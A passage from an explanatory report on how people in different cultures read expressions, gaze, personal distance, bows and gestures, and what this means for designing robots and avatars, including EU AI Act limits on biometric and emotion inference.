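Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were more than 60% stronger in North America and Europe than in Japan. The adjustment made virtually no difference among the United States, Canada, Britain, Poland, Portugal and the rest of Europe. A designer could use this to justify one strength setting across Europe and North America and a lower one in Japan, but the Japanese sample had only 61 people, and the instruction to be expressive may have affected Japanese and American participants differently.

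Differences between individuals were larger than differences between the two countries. Cowen and colleagues measured how much of each person's reported feeling that person's own face could explain, and how much of that a stranger's face could also explain. About 70% of what a person's own face explained was specific to that individual. The paper gives both 6% and 11% for the share specific to the country, and the rest was common to both countries. These percentages reflect what people felt about the videos as well as how they showed it, so they don't directly measure display rules. Still, they give little reason to expect that a machine could infer much about a person's face from their nationality.

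### What people make of a smile

The strength of a robot's smile matters mainly because of what people will conclude from it. *Be Careful Where You Smile* (Krys et al., 2016) reports how people in 44 cultures judged photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces. People in Germany and China rated the smiling faces as more intelligent, while people in Japan, Iran and Russia rated them as less intelligent. Smiling also did less to make a person seem honest in countries with more corruption. Because China and Japan differed, a designer who sets one level of smiling for "East Asia" would ignore a difference that may matter to users. However, photographs of strangers carry no context, and a smile for no visible reason may look more foolish than a smile of greeting.

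Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford, explains some of these differences by what people want to feel. European Americans tend to value excitement more than Chinese people do, and Chinese people tend to value calm more. In *Leaders' Smiles Reflect Cultural Differences in Ideal Affect*, Tsai and colleagues (2016) asked students in ten nations how they would ideally like to feel and examined the official photographs of those nations' legislators. Legislators had more excited smiles in nations where students valued excitement more, and calmer smiles where students valued calm more. An official portrait is similar to a designed face because its expression is chosen in advance to suit a large public, and it is weak evidence of how the legislator felt that day. Tsai's result concerns the kind of smile as well as the amount, so a closed, relaxed smile may suit some users better than a weaker version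 of a broad grin.

Rychlowska and colleagues (2015), in *Heterogeneity of Long-History Migration*, reanalyzed the 32-country survey and found that people favored open expression more in countries whose present population descends from migrants from many places over the past 500 years. The paper proposes that people who share neither a language nor customs have to make their feelings plain. In a separate study of nine countries, people's beliefs about why others smile, whether from pleasure, to be friendly or to assert superiority, were also related to migration history. The evidence is a correlation between countries, with all the difficulties already mentioned. If the explanation is right, it also applies to places within a country, such as a Tokyo airport full of people without a common language or customs. A robot there might need to show its expressions more plainly than one in a Tokyo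 neighborhood clinic.

### A face with only the rule

A display rule regulates how a person expresses a feeling they already have. If an American clerk and a Japanese clerk both follow the rule "show a little less", their expressions still vary with the day and the customer. Because a robot has no known feeling to weaken or mask, a display rule can only fabricate its expressions. "Show a little less" therefore has no meaning for a designed face until its makers specify a baseline expression.

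Designers must specify what triggers an expression, how strong it is, how long it lasts and what the face does between expressions, because a robot or avatar has no feeling to determine these things. Leaving the face still is also a choice, since a motionless face or a fixed half-smile still has a look.

Employers already write display rules for human staff. Psychologists call following these rules emotional labor, and they distinguish surface acting, where workers only show the expression, from deep acting, where they also try to feel the emotion. A robot can do only surface acting. *Emotional Labor* cites research in which service employees in France and the United States performed emotional labor differently, so a script written at an American head office is not a neutral starting point.

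Fridlund's account of expression suits machines better than Ekman's. On his account, a smile invites friendliness, so a robot can smile without pretending to feel joy, and its makers can judge the smile by whether people respond to it. But viewers may still infer feelings from the smile. Matsumoto, Kasri and Kooken (1999), in *American-Japanese Cultural Differences in Judgements of Expression Intensity and Subjective Experience*, asked people to rate separately how strong an expression looked and how strongly the person felt. Americans saw stronger displays, while Japanese viewers inferred stronger feelings. Matsumoto and Kupperbusch suggested that people who learn to hold back assume that others do too, and correct for it. People who made the same correction for a robot would attribute hidden emotion to a restrained face.

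On present evidence, a moderate strength of expression that the user can adjust is a better default than separate settings for each country. Makers would gain more by adapting expressions to the situation. Olympic athletes' expressions depended far more on whether they were on the mat or on the podium than on their nationality.

### Bad news from a care robot

A robot's expression has to fit what it is saying. Suppose a care robot in a nursing home has to tell a resident that the hospital has postponed her hip operation by two months. If its makers gave it a permanent slight smile to make it look friendly, it will smile while it tells her. That mistake is more likely than any cultural one.

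The Japanese students in Friesen's experiment, if Ekman was right, smiled to cover their own distress in front of a senior. A robot giving bad news has no distress to cover, so their smiles are a poor guide to whether it should smile in Japan. *Are you really smiling?* lists the things on which a display rule depends: who is showing the emotion, to whom, in what setting, and which emotion it is. The first two are different for the robot, so the students' rule may not hold. A designer would learn more from Japanese nurses and doctors giving bad news, but none of the experiments described here observed any.

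The robot should drop the smile before it speaks, lower its brow slightly and say plainly what has happened and what comes next. This expression can take the same form everywhere, but its strength needs more care because the resident will use it to judge how bad the news is. Two more months of pain are serious, but less so than a death, and a face of deep sorrow could make her think that the robot is hiding something worse. A milder expression could give the same impression to people who are used to restraint. If the makers do not know what she is used to, they should err on the side of too little expression, since it is easier for the robot to add concern in words than to undo alarm.

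A robot should not take a patient's smile as proof that she isn't upset, and it should not smile broadly back. In Matsumoto and Kupperbusch's experiment, some women watching an amputation looked happier when a professor was present but did not report feeling any better. The robot can ask the patient whether she has questions or would like to see a nurse. If her daughter is in the room, she may hide more or less of what she feels than she would alone, so the robot should ask again later when she is by herself.

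## Gaze, distance and gesture

The makers of the care robot must also decide where it looks while it gives the bad news, how close it stands and what it does with its hands. Most of the evidence on gaze compares East Asians with Europeans or North Americans, and the results conflict. A survey of 42 countries provides figures for distance in centimeters. Gesture covers several kinds of movement, and the meanings of some vary from place to place as much as the meanings of words do.

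### Looking and being looked at

Many psychologists have held that East Asians avoid eye contact because looking away shows respect. *Cultural differences in mutual gaze during face-to-face interactions* (Haensel, Smith and Senju) lists the older studies behind this claim. People in Britain and Italy rated keeping eye contact in conversation as more important than people in Japan and Hong Kong did. American managers made more eye contact than Japanese managers during business negotiations. In video recordings of doctors and patients, Chinese pairs looked at each other less often and more briefly than Canadian pairs.

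*Attention to Eye Contact in the West and East* (Akechi, Senju and colleagues, 2013) measured how long 20 Finnish and 20 Japanese students chose to look at another person and, separately, how they felt about being looked at. Each student sat opposite a woman from their own country, behind a window that could switch from opaque to clear. She kept a neutral, nearly motionless face and looked straight at the student, looked 30 degrees to one side or closed her eyes. Over five seconds, the students' hearts slowed more when she looked at them than when she looked away, a sign that she had caught their attention. This effect did not differ significantly between the two countries. The students then controlled the window themselves and kept it clear for as long as felt natural. They closed it after an average of 5.8 seconds when she was looking at them and 6.7 seconds when she wasn't, again with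 no significant difference between the countries.

Akechi and colleagues found that the Japanese and Finnish students rated the woman's face differently when she looked directly at them. The baseline was each student's rating of the same face with its eyes closed. On a seven-point scale, a direct gaze made her look 1.35 points angrier to the Japanese students and 0.40 points angrier to the Finns. The Japanese students also found her 1.85 points less approachable, while the Finns found her 0.60 points more approachable. The Japanese students rated her as less approachable than the baseline even when she looked to the side, so part of the difference may come from her unsmiling, open-eyed face and not from eye contact.

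We can learn little about conversation from the experiment, since nobody spoke and the window times don't show which part of the face the students were looking at. But many robots similarly stare in silence with a blank face and hardly blink, so their designers should take the ratings seriously, at least for Japanese users. Animated characters on a screen may cause less trouble, because in earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, a live person's direct gaze produced bodily responses that photographs of the same faces on a monitor did not.

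Head-mounted eye trackers have since allowed researchers to study real conversations. Haensel, Danvers and colleagues (2020), in *Culture modulates face scanning during dyadic social interactions*, recorded 56 British, Irish and Japanese adults as each talked to a research assistant in their own country. The groups did not differ significantly in how much of the time they looked at the assistant's face. During the assistant's self-introduction, however, the typical Japanese participant spent 85% of the time looking at the upper half of the face, compared with 53% for the typical British or Irish participant. This counts against the idea that Japanese people avoid eye contact, although they may have been looking at the space between the eyes.

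Haensel, Smith and Senju studied mutual gaze by putting eye trackers on both partners in a conversation. They recruited 40 people from China and Japan who had recently moved to London, and 40 Westerners, most of them British. Each person talked with a stranger who had the same native language. The East Asian pairs looked at each other's faces simultaneously for 61% of the time while introducing themselves, compared with 50% for the Western pairs. When they told each other stories, the figures were 43% and 29%. Both differences run against the usual claim that East Asians make less eye contact than Westerners.

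The eye-tracking results don't justify replacing the stereotype that East Asians avoid eye contact with its opposite. The trackers recorded looks at the face, not specifically at the eyes. The East Asian participants had chosen to live abroad, and they were chatting with strangers in a relaxed setting where nobody had authority over anyone else. Haensel and colleagues suggest that East Asians may look less at someone of higher status, but they did not test this. It would fit some of the older findings, which come from business negotiations and medical consultations. Other older findings come from people answering hard questions, and people everywhere may look away to think. "East Asians avoid eye contact" is too broad a rule to build into a robot, though the narrower rule that they look less at a superior might turn out to be true.

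People's gaze depended more on whether they were speaking or listening than on their culture. During the introductions in London, the typical participant in either group looked at the partner's face at least 95% of the time while listening. When they were speaking, this fell to 69% for East Asians and 52% for Westerners. The British, Irish and Japanese participants in the earlier experiment followed the same pattern. A robot could therefore look at people while they talk and look away now and then while it talks. That would suit every group in these two experiments and avoid the long stare that the Japanese students disliked.

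A glance away has to be large enough for people to notice. In *Eye Contact Perception in the West and East*, Uono and Hietanen (2015) showed Finnish and Japanese viewers neutral faces and asked whether each face was looking at them. Viewers tended to accept a slightly averted gaze as eye contact. The Finns made this error less often with Finnish faces than with Japanese ones, while the Japanese made it equally often with both. So a robot that lowers its eyes a few degrees out of politeness may still appear to be staring.

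The direction of an avatar's gaze may matter more to some users than to others. Senju, Vernetti and colleagues (2013), in *Cultural background modulates how we look at other persons’ gaze*, tracked the eyes of British and Japanese adults as they watched animated faces. The British looked more at the mouth and the Japanese mainly at the eyes. When the avatar looked to one side, the Japanese viewers followed its gaze more than the British viewers did. If an avatar's eyes wander for no reason, Japanese users are probably more likely to look for whatever it seems to have noticed. This is a reason to animate the eyes well for everyone, but not to make them behave differently in Japan.

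### Distance in centimeters

Proxemics, the study of how people use the distance between them, goes back to the American anthropologist Edward Hall. In 1966 Hall divided the space around a person into four zones. The intimate zone reached to 46 cm, the personal zone for friends to 122 cm, and the social zone for more formal dealings to 210 cm, with the public zone beyond that. Hall also thought that people in "contact" cultures (southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries) stood closer and touched more than people in "noncontact" cultures (northern Europe, North America and Asia).

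For *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017) surveyed 8,943 people in 42 countries, using a picture to limit the need for translation. The picture showed two human figures at the ends of a scale from 0 to 220 cm. Participants imagined being one figure and marked how close the other could come before a conversation became uncomfortable, once each for a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person. The answers are therefore the minimum distances people thought they would find comfortable, not the distances they actually keep.

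The average distance people preferred to keep from a stranger ranged from about 80 cm in Argentina to about 140 cm in Romania, with England near the middle at about 1 meter (Jarrett, 2017, *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world*). The conference robot that greets anyone between 0.5 and 2.5 meters away would therefore sometimes talk to people from closer than the average person in any of these countries prefers.

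Hall's two classes fit these results badly. Saudi Arabia, supposedly a contact culture, was among the three countries where people kept strangers farthest away. Romania was too, yet neighbouring Bulgaria was among the three where people let strangers come closest. A single setting for the Balkans would therefore be wrong in at least one of these two countries. The Romanian figure may not be representative, however, because it comes from only 56 people, 48 of whom were women.

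Sorokowska and colleagues also report whole-sample averages of 135 cm for strangers, 92 cm for acquaintances and 32 cm for close people. These numbers are a poor guide for designers because they are identical to the intercepts of the paper's statistical models, which are the values the models predict when temperature, age and all the other factors equal zero. The average for close people also can't be 32 cm, because the lowest national average was about 40 cm, in Norway.

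The estimated effects of age and sex are more useful, and they are small. Women wanted strangers to stay 3.7 cm farther away than men did, and acquaintances 2.7 cm. The preferred distance from acquaintances and from close people increased by 0.08 cm per year of age, so a 70-year-old would want about 4 cm more than a 20-year-old. Age made no reliable difference with strangers. The gap between women and men was wider in some countries, including Switzerland, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. The picture did not show whether the approaching figure was a man or a woman, and showing this might have changed the answers. Most earlier studies found that women prefer to stand closer than men do.

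Temperature had a larger effect. For every additional degree in a place's average annual temperature, people let strangers come 0.8 cm closer and kept a partner or close friend 1.3 cm farther away. If two places' averages differ by 20 degrees, people in the warmer place stand 16 cm closer to strangers and 25 cm farther from a partner or close friend. Sorokowska and colleagues speculate about the reasons, suggesting for example that people in cold countries huddle with those they love. Wealth, infectious disease, population growth and loyalty to one's own group did not predict distance in their models. The finding concerns differences between places, so it doesn't support adjusting a robot's distance to the day's weather.

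Temperature affects the distances people keep from strangers and from close people in opposite directions, so no country is simply "close" or "distant". Romanians kept strangers the farthest away but let close people come to about 50 cm, one of the smallest distances in the survey. Preferred distances for strangers and acquaintances were strongly correlated (0.69), while those for strangers and close people were much less so (0.38). A robot that lives with someone starts as a stranger, but after a year its owner may treat it as an acquaintance or something closer, so a fixed distance for each country would be wrong at some point even if it was right at the start.

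Preferred distance also changes over time. It rose by 54% worldwide, across all countries and types of relationship, between a large survey conducted two years before the Covid-19 pandemic and another in May and June 2021. For someone who used to be comfortable at 1 meter, that is another 54 cm, nearly the difference in preferred distance between Argentina and Romania. A table of distances by country would have been badly out of date within a few years.

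A telepresence robot carries a screen and a camera, and a person elsewhere drives it to attend a meeting or visit a relative. *My Telepresence, My Culture?* (2018) reports an online experiment in which 774 people in the United States and India took the role of the driver in a simulation. The distances they kept differed between the two countries in line with earlier research on people meeting face to face. Drivers apparently apply their own sense of personal space to the robot, at least in a simulation.

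A manufacturer that automates a robot's steering replaces the driver's habitual distance with its own default. It then has to decide whose custom to follow when, for example, an engineer in Mumbai uses the robot to visit an office in Chicago. The people in the office have the better claim because the machine is standing in front of them, and the driver can always ask to come closer.

### Hands, nods and bows

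Most of the gestures people make while talking have no fixed meaning. A speaker may hold her hands apart to show the length of a fish, then make the same movement to show the width of a door. *Cross-linguistic Views of Gesture Usage* (2015) distinguishes these spontaneous gestures, also called co-speech gestures, from emblems, which have a conventional meaning and make sense without speech. Co-speech gestures take their meaning from the words they accompany and must coincide with them precisely, so a robot that gestures half a second late is probably making a worse mistake than one that gestures in a foreign style.

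Co-speech gestures vary between cultures, but researchers are still working out how to measure the variation reliably. Universität Paderborn's *Roboter als Gesprächspartner* describes how German and Japanese researchers are trying to do so with a humanoid robot as an interviewer. The robot gets preschool children to explain everyday actions, which makes them gesture spontaneously. A robot has an advantage over a human interviewer, whose own gestures could influence the children's and would differ between countries.

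Pointing is harder to classify. In *Fifteen ways of looking at a pointing gesture*, Cooperrider defines it as a deliberate movement, usually with the hand, that people make to get someone else to look at something. Cooperrider calls pointing both a "protean universal" and a "widespread taboo", meaning that people everywhere point, but in different ways, and many have rules against some of those ways.

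Many people in Ghana consider it taboo to point with the left hand. Researchers watching Ghanaians give directions in the street saw some place their left hand on their lower back, as if to hide it. To indicate something on the left, people often pointed across the body with the right hand, even when this strained the arm. They sometimes pointed with both hands together, which does not break the taboo. People still sometimes pointed with the left hand alone. Many other African cultures associate the left hand with negative things and forbid its use for giving, receiving or eating.

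A single standard can accommodate Ghana's rule against pointing or handing over objects with the left hand. If a manufacturer makes all its robots use the right hand for both, they will avoid insulting Ghanaian users, and Norwegian users will hardly notice. The robot can turn its body when it has to point left. Rules that matter a great deal in one place and not at all elsewhere fit well in a single standard. This approach fails only when two places have opposite rules.

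The evidence on nodding from Japan is encouraging. Hokkaido University's *Nodding raises likability and approachability* reports an experiment in which 49 Japanese adults watched short clips of computer-generated figures that nodded, shook their heads or stayed still. Nodding raised the figures' approachability by 40%. The same effect can't be assumed in every country, since in Bulgaria, for example, a nod can mean no. The figures also weren't answering a question, which is when a misread nod does the most harm.

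The same researchers, Takayuki Osugi and Jun-ichiro Kawahara, have studied bowing in more countries. In October 2026 the news site PsyPost reported that Japanese viewers find people more attractive when they bow, while American viewers barely react. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds the “bowing effect” on attractiveness is cultural, not universal*, reported that the largest increase among Japanese viewers was 28 points on a 100-point scale.

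In *Effect of Bowing on Facial Attractiveness of Other Races*, Osugi and Kawahara showed Japanese and American participants computer-generated models of East Asian, European, South Asian and African appearance. The Japanese participants found all of the models more attractive when they bowed. Bowing had little or no effect on the American participants' ratings of any model. In two further experiments, the researchers varied the models' physical attractiveness, and both groups responded equally to the changes. The Americans were therefore looking at the models and using the rating scale much as the Japanese did.

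These results suggest that the response to a bow depends on the culture of the person who sees it and little on the apparent origin of the person bowing. If this extends to robots, a robot would not have to look Japanese for its bow to please a Japanese guest. However, all the models looked human, so the experiments do not show whether people would respond the same way to a wheeled machine.

Making bowing the default for East Asia is as risky as making it a universal default. *Cultural Difference in the Effect of Bowing on Perceptions of Attractiveness*, a companion paper, compared Japanese participants with people in the United States, Brazil, India, China and Taiwan. In its two experiments, bowing had a smaller effect on perceived attractiveness, or none, in all the groups outside Japan, especially when the bow was formal.

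The participants rated attractiveness, so an American who finds a bowing figure as attractive as a standing one could still think it odd, or feel mocked, when a hotel robot bows to her. These ratings are therefore not enough reason for a manufacturer to make its robots bow to everyone, even though bowing raises attractiveness a lot in Japan and seems to lower it little elsewhere.

### Gestures that cannot be averaged

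Emblems are the strongest case for localization. A raised thumb is praise in the United States but has traditionally been a crude insult in Iran. Convention gives the gesture its meaning, as it does with words. "Gift", for example, means a present in English and poison in German. Changing an emblem from country to country is much like translating a word, and hardly anyone thinks a robot should speak one language to everybody for the sake of consistency.

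Some emblems are shared across cultures. David Matsumoto and Hyi Sung Hwang drew up a list of verbal messages and compared the gestures that different cultural groups use for them. The shared gestures carried more basic messages than the gestures that differed, according to *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Emblematic Gestures* (2013), a summary by Humintell, the company that Matsumoto directs. Other emblems depend on a particular history. Crossing one's fingers for luck comes from older Christian traditions, according to Humintell's *Searching for Universal Gestures*, so someone from elsewhere has no way to guess what it means. Designers have to check each emblem individually, because even a gesture that feels natural to them may be local.

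Distance differs from gesture because it varies along a scale, and people broadly agree that nearer is more intimate and too near is intrusive. When users disagree only about how much distance is right, a value in between leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied but insults nobody. For example, a robot that stopped 110 cm from both an average Argentine and an average Romanian would miss each one's preferred minimum by 30 cm. A thumbs-up, which is praise to some people and an insult to others, has no such middle value.

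A single standard for distance should err on the side of too far, because standing too close usually bothers people more. Suppose, to invent a ratio, that each centimeter too close is three times as bad as each centimeter too far. If the robot moves back by one centimeter, everyone who felt crowded gains three units of comfort and everyone else loses one. The robot should therefore keep moving back until only a quarter of people feel crowded. If the ratio were nine to one, it should move back until only a tenth did. At 140 cm, a robot would not crowd the average person in any of the 42 countries, though it would seem a little aloof in Buenos Aires.

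Length of gaze is also graded, so similar reasoning applies. Some signals, such as bows, are both conventional and graded. In Japan, Dolan explains, a 15-degree bow is a greeting in passing, a 30-degree bow shows respect to a senior colleague, and a 45-degree bow expresses deep gratitude or an apology. In another experiment, Japanese participants judged a brief 45-degree bow right for thanks and one held for about two seconds right for an apology. A designer who is unsure whether the robot should greet or apologize can't compromise on 30 degrees, because that would show respect to a senior colleague instead.

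Localizing emblems works only if the machine can identify who is watching, and it can't adapt one gesture to each person in a mixed group. When a robot guide congratulates a tour group on finding the right platform, both Americans and Iranians may see its thumbs-up, and looking up the country it is in won't help. Its makers can leave out the gesture and have the robot say "well done". An emblem by definition stands in for words, so a machine that can talk never strictly needs one.

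## How a machine is made to adapt

A robot that adapts to its user has to work out which customs apply, choose a behavior that fits them, turn that behavior into movement, and correct itself if the person reacts badly. A mistake in the first step affects the later ones. For example, a robot that identifies a Thai guest as Japanese will bow when it should press its palms together, even if it moves well.

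### Working out which customs apply

Location is the least intrusive cue to a person's culture, because the robot needs no information about the person. Its owner can set the country once, at installation. That setting will suit most patients at a neighborhood clinic in Osaka, but it will be wrong for many travelers at the airport.

The language a visitor speaks is a better clue to their culture, and a talking robot has to recognize it anyway. But a Spanish speaker may come from Madrid or Lima, and at an international conference most people will probably address the robot in English. The robot also can't use language to choose its greeting unless the visitor speaks first.

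A stated preference is the most accurate cue, and it need not be intrusive. A visitor can tap "no handshake" on a screen without revealing where she comes from or why she prefers this. But asking takes time, and many people don't know how they want a robot to greet them. Gosetti and Jack recommend an optional setting that lets users choose a character's cultural style, partly to comply with data protection law. Museum visitors, for example, could choose from a range of guides. A stated nationality, like the one linked to the conference badge, is weaker evidence because, even when it is correct, the robot still has to guess which greeting the person wants.

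Appearance is both the least accurate cue and the most intrusive. A woman with Japanese grandparents may have spent her whole life in São Paulo, and she can't stop a robot with a camera from classifying her as Japanese, or even know that it is doing so. Hussain and colleagues deliberately kept their badge-reading robot from inferring culture from looks. But in 2015 Trovato and colleagues, whose robot needed an operator to type in the circumstances of each meeting, suggested that cameras could detect a person's gender, age and race instead. Detecting race this way would now almost certainly be illegal in the European Union.

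### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Since 2 February 2025, *Article 5* has banned AI systems that sort individual people by their biometric data, such as images of their faces, to work out their race, sexual orientation, sex life, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept that start date.

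The list does not include nationality, culture or language. A robot may therefore use the nationality a visitor gave at registration, or answer in the language she speaks. But if a robot guessed "Japanese" from a face, its makers would struggle to argue that it had not inferred race. Guessing from the sound of a voice could raise the same problem, since a voice can also be biometric data.

Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the examples of a call center that tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice, and a system that monitors students' attention. A robot in a hotel lobby could read emotions from the guests' faces without breaking this rule, but not from the receptionists' faces.

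Where emotion recognition is legal, the Act still lists it among its high-risk uses, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The July amendment postponed documentation, testing, monitoring and other duties for these uses to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The high-risk list also includes biometric categorization, so cameras that guess gender or age may fall under the same rules.

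### Looking up a greeting

Once the robot has a cue, the simplest way to choose a behavior is to look it up. Hussain and colleagues call their system SEAGR, and they write its selection rule as a function, Φ, of the badge b:

Φ(b) = the greeting stored for profile c, if badge b matches a profile c on the attendee list

Φ(b) = the neutral greeting, if it matches none

Each stored greeting combines a gesture with a phrase. These are six of the nine:

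| Nationality | Gesture | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Bow | "Konnichiwa" |
| India | Namaste | "Namaste" |
| Germany | Offered hand | "Guten Tag" |
| United Arab Emirates | None | "As-salamu Alaikum" |
| Thailand | Wai | "Sawasdee" |
| Nigeria | Nod | "Hello" |

Anyone can read a table and correct a bad row, but the categories in this one are crude. "As-salamu Alaikum" is a Muslim greeting, so the robot in effect guesses a visitor's religion from her nationality. "Konnichiwa" and "Guten Tag" are daytime greetings and would sound odd at an evening reception. The table also lists more gestures than the prototype can perform. The prototype has commands for a namaste, a bow, a handshake and a nod but none for a wai, so a Thai visitor would presumably get the Indian namaste.

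SEAGR then adjusts the greeting to the visitor's mood. A camera finds the face, and software classifies it as relaxed, neutral, stressed or unknown. The robot multiplies the normal size of the gesture by a factor, α:

final size = α × normal size

The same factor scales a gesture's size and duration: 1 for a relaxed visitor, 0.85 for one whose state is neutral or unknown, and 0.65 for a stressed one. A stressed visitor therefore gets a smaller, briefer gesture at the same average speed.

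Hussain and colleagues intend this adjustment to change how the robot performs a greeting, not which greeting it performs. The two are hard to separate in a bow. If the robot's normal bow is the 30 degrees that show respect to a senior colleague in Japan, it bows only 19.5 degrees to a stressed visitor, which is closer to a greeting in passing. The software may also wrongly classify a visitor as stressed, because it can't distinguish distress from a face that looks tense at rest. The designers chose the factors by their own judgment, and without user studies, nobody knows whether visitors would notice or like the adjustment.

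### Weighing the circumstances

Nationality is only one influence on a greeting. Trovato and colleagues' robot, ARMAR-IIIb, also weighs circumstances such as relative rank, using a formula called naive Bayes:

p(greeting | circumstances) ∝ p(greeting) × p(circumstance 1 | greeting) × p(circumstance 2 | greeting) × …

The left side is the probability that a greeting is right in the given circumstances, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that 40% of greetings in a country are bows and 30% are handshakes. Half of all bows go to superiors and half go to strangers, two groups that can overlap, while 20% of handshakes go to superiors and 40% to strangers. For a superior who is also a stranger, the bow scores 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the handshake 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024, so the robot bows.

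Trovato and colleagues chose naive Bayes because it needs little data, and the sociological studies they relied on were full of gaps. A study of how men and women shake hands may not mention rank, for example. They also modified the formula to give less weight to incomplete information. The method assumes that each circumstance has its own separate effect. Trovato and colleagues consider this appropriate for greetings, but it is doubtful, because how someone greets a boss who is also an old friend probably can't be predicted from how people greet bosses and how they greet friends.

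Le Quyen Dang, Tuyen and colleagues (2017) adapted a robot's emotional reactions to culture in *Encoding cultures in robot emotion representation*. They showed the humanoid robot Pepper sets of pictures that Indian, American and European people had rated for emotion. Pepper then responded differently to the same picture depending on whose ratings it had learned from, which means it also picks up any quirks of the people who did the rating.

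### Building a face from what viewers expect

A choice such as "look delighted" still has to be turned into movement. An animator would normally start from a theory of what delight looks like. Reverse correlation instead starts from random faces and works backward from what viewers say about them. Rachael Jack's group used this method to find the four shared patterns and the accents.

Gosetti and Jack describe how researchers build a three-dimensional computer model of the face from scans of people of different ethnicities, sexes and ages. To study expressions, the researchers animate this face with random combinations of action units, the numbered muscle movements. A participant watches each animation and reports which emotion she sees, if any. After typically about 1,200 trials, the researchers calculate which movements went with which answers. This gives them a model of the expression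 that participant expects, which they then test on other people from the same group.

Participants have to see so many animated faces because most of the faces don't show any particular expression. Suppose that raised eyebrows appear in half of the animations, but in 70 of the 100 that a participant calls "delighted". If eyebrows made no difference to her, the number would fall between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time, so 70 is strong evidence that she expects a delighted face to have raised eyebrows. With a tenth as many animations, she might call only ten "delighted", and seven of those could easily have raised eyebrows by chance.

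Because the faces are random, the method can reveal features that no theory predicted, which is valuable in cultures that psychologists have studied little. But it records whatever the raters expect, including their prejudices. Gosetti and Jack's example concerns the shape and coloring of still faces, not expressions. White Western participants judged the trustworthiness of 1,200 faces from each of three ethnic groups. They found Black African and East Asian faces more trustworthy when the features typical of those groups were weaker. The Black faces they trusted, for instance, had smaller mouths and lighter skin around the eyes than the average Black face. A company that used these ratings to design a trustworthy Black character would build the raters' bias into the character's face.

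This problem may affect expressions less than features, but expressions depend just as much on who does the rating. A model based on "East Asian" raters may not suit viewers in every part of East Asia, and each new group needs its own raters. The method could in principle avoid groups, because it produces a separate model for each participant. But rating 1,200 faces at three seconds each takes an hour, and few people will spend that long training a museum guide. Most users would therefore get their group's model, and the individual differences that the method preserves would be lost.

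### Letting users set the movement

Many robots have no movable face and have to express emotion with the body. *From Multicultural Agents to Culture-Aware Robots* (Rehm, 2013) explains why copying people from video is a poor way to design these movements. Someone has to label what the people in the video are doing, and the labeler's own culture affects what looks normal to them. A robot also has fewer joints than a person, so a faithful copy may still look wrong.

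Rehm asked potential users to design the movements instead. In an online experiment, participants watched a small humanoid robot, Nao, knock on a door. They adjusted the knock's speed, its power and the directness of its path to make it look angry, disgusted, afraid, happy, sad or surprised. Each control had three levels, so there were only 27 possible knocks for six emotions. Danish, German, Greek and Japanese participants submitted about 600 entries.

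The clearest difference was in the weak knock, which was paired with sadness in the German entries and fear in the Japanese entries, whatever its speed and path. Rehm used the entries to build a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that produces likely settings for the three controls from a given culture and emotion.

Rehm had not yet tested whether anyone would recognize the emotions in the movements. A knock that its designers meant to seem fearful may just look weak to others from the same country. The participants were also mostly men (65%) and young, with an average age of 28.5, so the Japanese entries may not suit a robot in a Japanese nursing home.

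### Learning gestures from speakers

A knock needs three settings, but a robot that talks has to move its arms continuously and in time with its words. Early programs used hand-written rules that matched features of a sentence to stored gestures. More recent ones learn from video, and a few are designed to learn cultural styles.

For *SICAGE*, Gjaci, Sgorbissa and Murino (2026) collected 106 hours of TED talks by 764 speakers in four groups: Italians, Japanese, Turks and Indians speaking Hindi. Software tracked nine points on each speaker's upper body, from the head to the wrists, but not the fingers, which were often blurred or out of frame. The system can therefore learn the broad movements of co-speech gestures but not emblems such as the thumbs-up.

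A classifier first learns to identify which of the four groups a speaker belongs to, using the sound and transcript of the speech. For each clip, it produces an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that summarizes the patterns it detects. Gjaci and colleagues add a penalty during training to discourage the classifier from relying on patterns peculiar to one speaker. A second program, the generator, then learns to produce movement. Guided by the sound, the transcript, the embedding and the preceding second of movement, it starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps until a plausible movement remains. It can produce four seconds of gesture in under 14 milliseconds, which is fast enough for live conversation.

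Any test of such a system has to use speakers who were absent from its training. Each speaker belongs to only one group, so a program that can identify the speaker can also identify the group. Suppose an Italian engineer in the training videos always chops the air with her left hand. If the test includes other clips of her, the program can label them "Italian" because of the chop, without having learned how Italians in general gesture. The risk is especially high here because a new five-second clip starts every half second, so neighboring clips are almost identical. Gjaci and colleagues therefore put different people in the training and test sets, which they say earlier work often failed to do.

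With this safeguard, a separate classifier given only movement data identified the group with about 45% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for the four groups), compared with 25% for guessing. Movement therefore carries some information about people's group, but the classifier was still wrong more often than right. Most of the variation in gesture must come from something else, such as personality or the subject of the talk.

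A classifier that used speech and text was right about 98% of the time, but the four groups speak four different languages, so it could have scored that well by telling Hindi from Japanese, for example. Gjaci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to separate culture from language, and their data would not have allowed it, because no two groups share a language. Recordings of bilingual people giving the same talk in both languages would help separate the two.

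The generator's results suggest that knowing the country adds little. Gjaci and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no embedding and one that received only a label for the group. On a measure of the distance between generated movement and that of real speakers, the full system scored 1.03, the version without an embedding 1.60 and the version with the label 1.63. If the embedding helped by identifying the group, the label should have helped too. The embedding probably helps because it carries other information about how the person is speaking. The movement-only classifier scored 44.6 out of 100 at identifying the intended group from gestures generated with the embedding, and 43.4 from gestures generated without it.

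Twenty people from various cultural backgrounds then rated 30-second clips from 0 to 10. For how well the gestures matched the culture, the full system averaged 6.16, the version without the embedding 5.81, and real speakers 6.98. The embedding therefore closed about 30% of the gap between the version without it and real speakers. Its effect is statistically significant (p = 0.038), but this was one of several comparisons, and about one in twenty would pass that test by chance even if the embedding made no difference. For Turkish clips, the version without the embedding scored slightly higher.

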